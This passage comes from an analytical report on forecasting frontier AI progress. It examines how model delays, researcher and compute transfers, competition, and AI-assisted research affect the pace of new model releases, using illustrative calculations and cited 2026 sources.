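Developers now use their models to help with research, so a late model also slows the work on its successors. However, the loss is small if the previous model is nearly as useful. Suppose, with an invented number, that the new model would make research 7 per cent faster than the current one does. A 42-day delay then loses 42 × 0.07, or about three days of research. If the speedup were 30 per cent, the loss would be almost 13 days. The AI Futures Project's model is more detailed, but this arithmetic shows how a six-week delay to a model can set research back by only a few days.

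A much shorter wait can have a larger effect than the one-time pretraining delay if a company repeats it for every new frontier model, because the effects add up. Anthropic has also decided, as an experiment, not to use a new frontier model for capabilities research until 14 days after training it. Lifland projects that keeping this rule while AI takes over more and more AI research would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that even a 60-day wait adds only about four months of delay because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. These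 projections all rely on the same group's modelling, so they are not independent evidence for one another.

The estimate of two to three days leaves out the staff Anthropic is moving, whose move may cause a longer delay. Suppose they make up a tenth of the people working on capabilities, a figure chosen only for illustration. With equal weights on labour and compute and λ at 0.7, research would slow by 3.6 per cent, or about 13 days over a year. The delay would be longer if the senior leads among them are hard to replace.

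A forecaster predicting when Anthropic will release its next flagship should start from the six-week delay, subtract a little for the research that continues, and allow for an extension. At its usual pace, the frontier gains about 1.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index in six weeks. The uncertainty in a single model's score is larger than that, so the delay may be impossible to detect in the model's score.

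### What hiring and money can shorten

The times in the table are rough estimates, based on cases such as Meta's nine-month rebuild of its pretraining methods.

| Cause of the delay | What could shorten it | How long that takes |
|---|---|---|
| Disappointing results | Researchers who have solved the problem elsewhere, and compute for their experiments | Weeks for a known fix, nine months or more for a new recipe |
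| Too few chips | Renting a cluster that already works | Weeks to a few months, if one is available and legal to use |
| Unsuitable chips | Engineers who can adapt the software, or different chips | A year or more |
| Late buildings or power | Renting elsewhere, or generating power on site | Weeks to months for a rental, over a year for a new site |
| Government order | Better safeguards, if those are the government's concern | Up to the government |
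| Postponement for safety | More security and alignment staff | Weeks to months |

As Brooks's law suggests, hiring after a delay rarely rescues the delayed model. The main exception is a new hire who already knows how to fix the problem. OpenAI tried to improve Orion partly by paying people to write new code and solve mathematics problems for its training data, a process the *Journal* described as slow.

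Money helps most with a shortage of chips, but only where a company is free to buy them. Fortune (2026) reports that DeepSeek raised $7 billion in June 2026. Four months later, Shan and Patel (2026) still wrote in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs". US export controls restrict its access to Nvidia's best chips, and Chinese alternatives are still catching up. Feng (2026) reports in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* that Chinese chips work well for inference but struggle with training, which is far more complex.

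DeepSeek's chief executive told investors that he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips in the fourth quarter at the earliest, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. Li (2026) reports in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* that DeepSeek plans to use them as the main training hardware for its next generation of models. If that works, DeepSeek will have taken about two years to solve the problem that reportedly delayed R2.

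### Updating a forecast

A forecaster can calculate how far a reported delay should move a probability. In an example with invented numbers, a company has a 40 per cent chance of reaching the frontier within a year. Reporters write about delays at 60 per cent of the companies that succeed and 80 per cent of those that fail.

Out of 100 such companies, 40 succeed, and 24 of these have a reported delay. The other 60 fail, and 48 of these have one. That makes 72 companies with delays, of which 24 succeed:

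chance of success after a reported delay = 24 / (24 + 48) = 33 per cent

The chance falls by only seven points because delays are common among successful companies too. A year without a reported delay would be more informative, because 16 of the 28 companies without one succeed, which raises the chance to 57 per cent.

Knowing the cause of a delay can matter far more than knowing that there was one. The next table divides the same 60 and 80 per cent among the causes, assuming one main cause for each company.

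| Cause | Share of successful companies | Share of failing companies | Chance of success if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disappointing results | 10% | 35% | 16% |
| Too few or unsuitable chips | 12% | 16% | 33% |
| Late buildings or power | 14% | 14% | 40% |
| Postponement for safety | 18% | 12% | 50% |
| Government order | 6% | 3% | 57% |
| Any delay | 60% | 80% | 33% |

A delay caused by disappointing results cuts the chance that the model is strong by more than half, while a delay caused by a late building leaves it unchanged. A delay ordered by a government or chosen for safety raises the chance, assuming governments and developers mostly hold back strong models. For real companies, the numbers behind these estimates would be guesses, but a forecaster who writes them down can see which guess matters most.

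The table's figures are for a forecaster who knows the true cause of the delay, but a company with a weak model has an obvious reason to say it is being cautious. Suppose a third of the companies with disappointing results say they are waiting for safety reasons. The chance of success after a safety explanation then falls from 50 to 38 per cent, slightly below the forecaster's starting estimate. Evidence that is hard to fake, such as Anthropic's transfer of senior staff, makes 50 per cent more reasonable.

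Several articles about one delay count as one piece of evidence. A forecaster who counted the *Financial Times* report on R2 and two retellings of it once would lower the 40 per cent to 33, but one who counted each article separately would lower it to 22.

A delay also matters more when the release was expected close to the forecast's deadline. If the deadline is the end of the year, a six-week delay pushes a model due in December past it but makes little difference for one due in April.

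## Whether one company's gain speeds up the whole frontier

Seven of the eleven recruits Meta named in June 2025 came from OpenAI, which was far ahead of Meta at the time. The best model comes from whichever company is ahead, so a hire that speeds up a trailing company's next model can also delay the next record-setting model by slowing the leader.

### Moving researchers compared with adding them

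Suppose a leader has 100 researchers and a follower has 50, all equally good, and each company's research output is the square root of its headcount (λ = 0.5 in the earlier formula). The leader produces 10 units of research and the follower 7.07. If the follower hires 20 of the leader's researchers, the leader's output falls to √80, or 8.94, and the follower's rises to √70, or 8.37. The table compares this transfer with three other changes.

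| Change | Leader's output | Follower's output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 researchers move from leader to follower | −11% | +18% | +1.4% |
| 20 researchers move from follower to leader | +10% | −23% | −3.7% |
| 20 newcomers join the follower | none | +18% | +7.6% |
| 20 newcomers join the leader | +10% | none | +5.6% |

Moving researchers to the follower raises the total slightly because they duplicate less of their colleagues' work in a smaller team. But the leader then needs 13.4 months for research that would have taken 12, which delays its next model by about six weeks. The follower is still slower than the leader, so on these numbers it never catches up, and the frontier slows down. Twenty newcomers from outside both companies would add about five times as much to the total without slowing either company.

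The total matters more if the companies learn from each other. In this transfer, the leader loses 1.06 units and the follower gains 1.30. The leader would break even only if it received about four-fifths of the follower's extra results and didn't already have them. Two companies that keep their methods secret are unlikely to share that much.

Real transfers usually take a much smaller share of the leader's staff. At the growth rate Zeki found for OpenAI, a research team of 400 adds seven people in about ten days, though replacing the experience of seven who left would take longer. OpenAI's best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by 11.7 points in the year to August 2026, compared with an average of 12.5 for the seven followers. The difference is about three weeks of progress and could easily be chance.

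Compute can also move between companies. When SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic in May 2026, the capacity went from a follower to one of the leaders. A deal like this can speed up the frontier even if the two companies together produce slightly less research.

### How methods spread

Companies have rarely kept new technology to themselves for long. *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (Mansfield, 1985) surveyed 100 American firms and found that rivals generally learned the details of a new product or process within about a year. AI capabilities seem to spread at least that fast. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes that anything the best models can do is likely to be widely available in less than a year. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, performed as well as the best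 closed models had six to seven months earlier.

These lags measure how quickly followers catch up, but not whether followers speed up the leader. A follower can match a capability by training on a stronger model's answers, and the leader learns nothing from that. The frontier moves faster only if the follower discovers something new and the leader learns of it through a publication, a new hire or a product it can study.

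Studies of inventors who change jobs provide some evidence on hiring. In *Recruiting for Ideas* (2011), Singh and Agrawal compared how often companies cited an inventor's earlier patents before and after hiring that person. Citations rose by about 219 per cent after the hire. Almost half of the increase came from recruits building on their own earlier work, so recruits bring ideas with them, but their new colleagues pick up only some of those ideas.

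In *Does the Mobility of R&D Labor Increase Innovation?*, a study of Danish firms, Kaiser, Kongsted and Rønde (2015) counted patents at both the old and the new employer. Moves between companies raised the combined number of patents. The old employer sometimes benefited if the person left for another company that patented actively. In *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023) studied changes in American state laws from 1991 to 2014. An average-sized increase in the enforceability of non-compete clauses reduced patenting by 16 to 19 per cent over the next ten years.

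Together, these studies are good evidence that an industry invents more when its researchers can move freely. They are weaker evidence about the AI frontier, because they count leaders' and followers' inventions together, and because we can't infer much about the next model from an effect that takes ten years to build. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are based, already refuses to enforce most non-compete clauses. AI researchers there move often, so another round of hiring from rivals probably spreads less new knowledge than the first moves did.

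Hiring from rivals can also make companies more secretive. A company that expects its researchers to leave has a reason to publish less and to tell fewer employees how its best methods work. DeepMind's six-month embargo on sensitive papers is consistent with this, but competition for customers alone could explain it.

### Competition and duplicated work

Another strong competitor may push the leaders to work faster. Google is the best-documented example of this kind of reaction. Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) reports that Google declared a "code red" in late 2022, after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, because it feared for its search business. Tokenfeed's *Google forms elite team to catch up to the AI it fell* reports that DeepMind later assembled a team to improve Gemini's coding, with Google's co-founder Sergey Brin directly involved,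 after an internal assessment found Anthropic's programming tools better than Google's.

Such responses partly move effort from one project to another. Sebastian Borgeaud ran DeepMind's pretraining before he led the coding team. A DeepMind employee quoted in Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) said Google hadn't made agentic coding (programming by AI agents) a priority while it rushed to defend search from ChatGPT. If that is right, pressure from OpenAI contributed to Google's weakness against another rival.

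In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) found that more competition in British industries went with more patenting up to a point, and with less beyond it. They explain this by the distance between rivals. Companies level with each other innovate to get ahead, while a company far behind may stop trying because catching up would earn it little. A purchase that brings a company within a few months of the leaders should therefore create more pressure than one that moves it from two years behind to one.

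Google's recovery in September 2026 shows that a company can improve a lot without moving the frontier. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports a score of 53 for the new model, 23 points above Google's previous model outside its smaller Flash line and 12 above its best Flash model. That only brought Google level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and Claude Opus 5.5 was at 58 on the same index in October. Meta's Muse Wonder Full also came close to the top that month without raising the best score. Anthropic and OpenAI then set new records in November. Pressure from Google and Meta might have hurried those releases, but the two leaders had been setting records all year. Competition can also lead a company to release a finished model sooner, which advances the public frontier without speeding up research.

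A follower repeats much of the leaders' work while catching up. Tadepalli notes that researchers can discover an idea only once, and that they have already made some of the easy improvements, such as filtering repeated passages out of the training data. A follower that spends nine months rediscovering known improvements adds nothing to the world's knowledge in that time. Its work becomes useful to the field once it has caught up and starts trying things the leaders haven't.

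### Where new people and chips come from

High pay could speed up the field by attracting people who would otherwise do something else, though perhaps not quickly. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) found that when the American government spent more on research, a significant part of the money went into higher wages, because the number of scientists responds slowly. Estimates that ignore these wage increases could overstate the effect of such spending by 30 to 50 per cent.

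Frontier AI is a small field, so it can grow faster than science as a whole by hiring physicists, software engineers and university researchers. By Zeki's count, research staff were growing at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind at the same time, so many of their hires must come from outside the three companies. Those hires resemble the newcomers in the example more than the transfers. But companies pay their record sums mostly for people who have already worked on frontier models, and training more of them takes years.

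When well-known people leave, their old colleagues may also produce less, as the collaborators of star scientists did after the star died. Noam Shazeer and John Jumper announced in June 2026 that they were leaving Google. In July, Axios reported that morale at DeepMind was low. Some employees blamed a military contract, and others blamed the feeling of being one step behind competitors. An engineer told Fortune in August that Google was having "a big internal debacle" and that it usually responds to such problems by reorganising and reallocating compute.

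Google released Argon to selected users about seven weeks after that report, so the disruption didn't stop it from catching up with OpenAI's model. It's also hard to tell cause from effect, because people are more likely to leave a company that has already fallen behind. Some researchers also keep working with a company after they leave it. Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* announces that Jeff Dean, who had spent 27 years there, and Sanjay Ghemawat are starting their own company. Google is a founding investor and will keep working with them on research.

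Spending on chips is more likely to increase the total supply of chips than spending on famous researchers is to increase the supply of researchers. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice the computing power it shipped in the second quarter. The company shipped 65 per cent more chips, and the rest of the increase came from a more powerful design. Orders from frontier developers help pay for this growth, although a factory or power station ordered today won't help a model due next spring.

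Frontier developers can also take chips from other uses. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. The rest included chips used for recommendation systems, by smaller AI companies and to run open-weight models. A developer that outbids those users adds to the compute at the frontier without directly slowing another frontier developer, but it raises everyone's costs. Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause of the 30 per cent rise in chip rental prices in early 2026.

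This source of extra compute will run out if the leaders keep growing faster than the supply. In an example from Epoch AI, two companies start with a combined 20 per cent of the world's AI compute, and their compute grows 33 per cent faster than the total each year. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five. After that, one leader could expand quickly only by taking chips from the other or by paying for more production. Epoch AI estimates that total AI capital expenditure is already close to $1 trillion a year, and calculates that this spending would have to more than double annually for compute to quadruple every year from then on.

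### When AI systems do part of the research

The supply of new researchers matters less if AI systems can do their work. Observers disagree about how far this has gone. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes the two main views. Some see the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

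OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the most detailed figures on use. By mid-August, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation used more than $600 of AI computation a day through coding agents, at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users used more than $7,000. Over 240 working days, these amounts come to $144,000 and $1.7 million a year, though OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower. In total, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work, whereas before June they had worked less than people did.

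Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, describes a chart in which the median is about $150 a day in June and early July, then rises steeply to about $600 in late August. Willison's best guess is that employees had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in the first half of 2026.

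Agent use is a poor measure of progress, because an agent can spend a day on something that doesn't help. OpenAI also reports that each of its researchers was running more experiments on average than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, but its supply of chips had also grown a great deal. People still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents wrote code, monitored runs and solved technical problems, while high-level planning remained a minimal share of their output.

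Google's October 2026 *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research, in which AI was automating some parts but humans remained involved. Yet AI was already writing 75 per cent of Google's new code, up from 25 per cent in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by*. A company can therefore automate most of its programming without significantly changing its overall pace.

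According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said on 29 November that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. He also credited self-improvement with the faster launch schedule, according to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

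The finding and the remark can both be true, because AI can contribute a great deal to each improvement while the next one gets harder to find, leaving the pace unchanged. The situation may also have changed in the six weeks between the report and the interview, though that is a short time. Four releases are weak evidence of faster research, since the models differ partly in how they trade speed for depth. Both statements also suited the occasion, since a safety report is more reassuring if research isn't speeding itself up, and an executive discussing successful launches has good reason to praise the methods behind them.

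The strongest evidence of a speed-up is METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled since October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, and that METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. AI's role is less certain than the measured pace because Anthropic's computing capacity and staff were also growing very fast.

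Faster research doesn't necessarily make progress keep accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips if each additional ECI point made research at least 15 per cent more productive. Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them four times as productive, after models had gained about 16 points since early 2025. That is a gain of 9 per cent per point, and the engineers probably overestimated. If AI had only doubled their productivity, the gain would be 4.4 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to rise as models improve.

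Direct tests of AI's research ability give mixed results. From developers' own reports on their models, Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI generally outperforms people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but often fails at complex debugging. They add that benchmark questions differ from the problems of training a real model. They also cite two studies that differ on the quality of AI's research ideas. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2025) found that AI's ideas were rated highly compared with human ones. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) found weaknesses in both coming up with ideas and carrying them out.

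### Chips or judgement

If agents can do most research tasks, a developer can get more research done by running more agents, and its main expense becomes compute instead of hiring. Agents don't need months to settle in, and a rival can't hire them away. Compute is also easy to redirect. When OpenAI restricted the use of its Astra models for security reasons in August 2026, the chips allocated to a set of Astra training and research runs fell by 59 per cent the following week. Use by other models rose enough to offset about 85 per cent of the fall. OpenAI expects that compute may limit progress more as other bottlenecks ease.

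Cheap agents could instead make good judgement more valuable. Someone still has to decide which of many possible experiments get the chips, and a bad choice wastes more when agents can work on it day and night. OpenAI's researchers still set priorities and choose which results to pursue. The weaknesses that Trehan and Chopra found in AI's ideas also suggest that people with good ideas remain hard to replace.

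Tadepalli's model of research tasks shows when each case holds. In the model, AI can do some tasks and only people can do the rest, and progress needs both. The table shows how much research output rises when a company hires 10 per cent more researchers, using his elasticity between tasks of 0.61. It measures AI labour by the number of researchers AI could replace on the tasks it can do.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour compared with human labour | Gain from 10% more researchers |
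|---|---|---|
| 50% | equal | 5.0% |
| 50% | 10 times | 8.0% |
| 50% | 100 times | 9.5% |
| 90% | 10 times | 1.0% |
| 90% | 100 times | 3.2% |

When AI can do only half of the tasks, adding more of it makes people more valuable, because the tasks it can't do limit progress. Once it can do nine-tenths of them, extra people matter much less until AI labour becomes extremely plentiful. The model leaves out the chips that experiments need, so it probably overstates how much either people or AI agents can add at a company short of compute.

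Human researchers may not keep their advantage in judgement. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. A company paying for someone's judgement over four years is therefore betting that models won't match it before the contract ends. The bet is safer if the company needs that judgement for a model due within a year, especially if the person has already chosen successful directions for a frontier model.

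AI research tools can also spread one company's gain to its rivals. The Decoder reports that some DeepMind employees may use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so a better Claude can speed up work on Gemini. This happens only with models that a developer sells. If Anthropic kept its strongest model for its own researchers, the model could still advance the frontier, but DeepMind could not use it.
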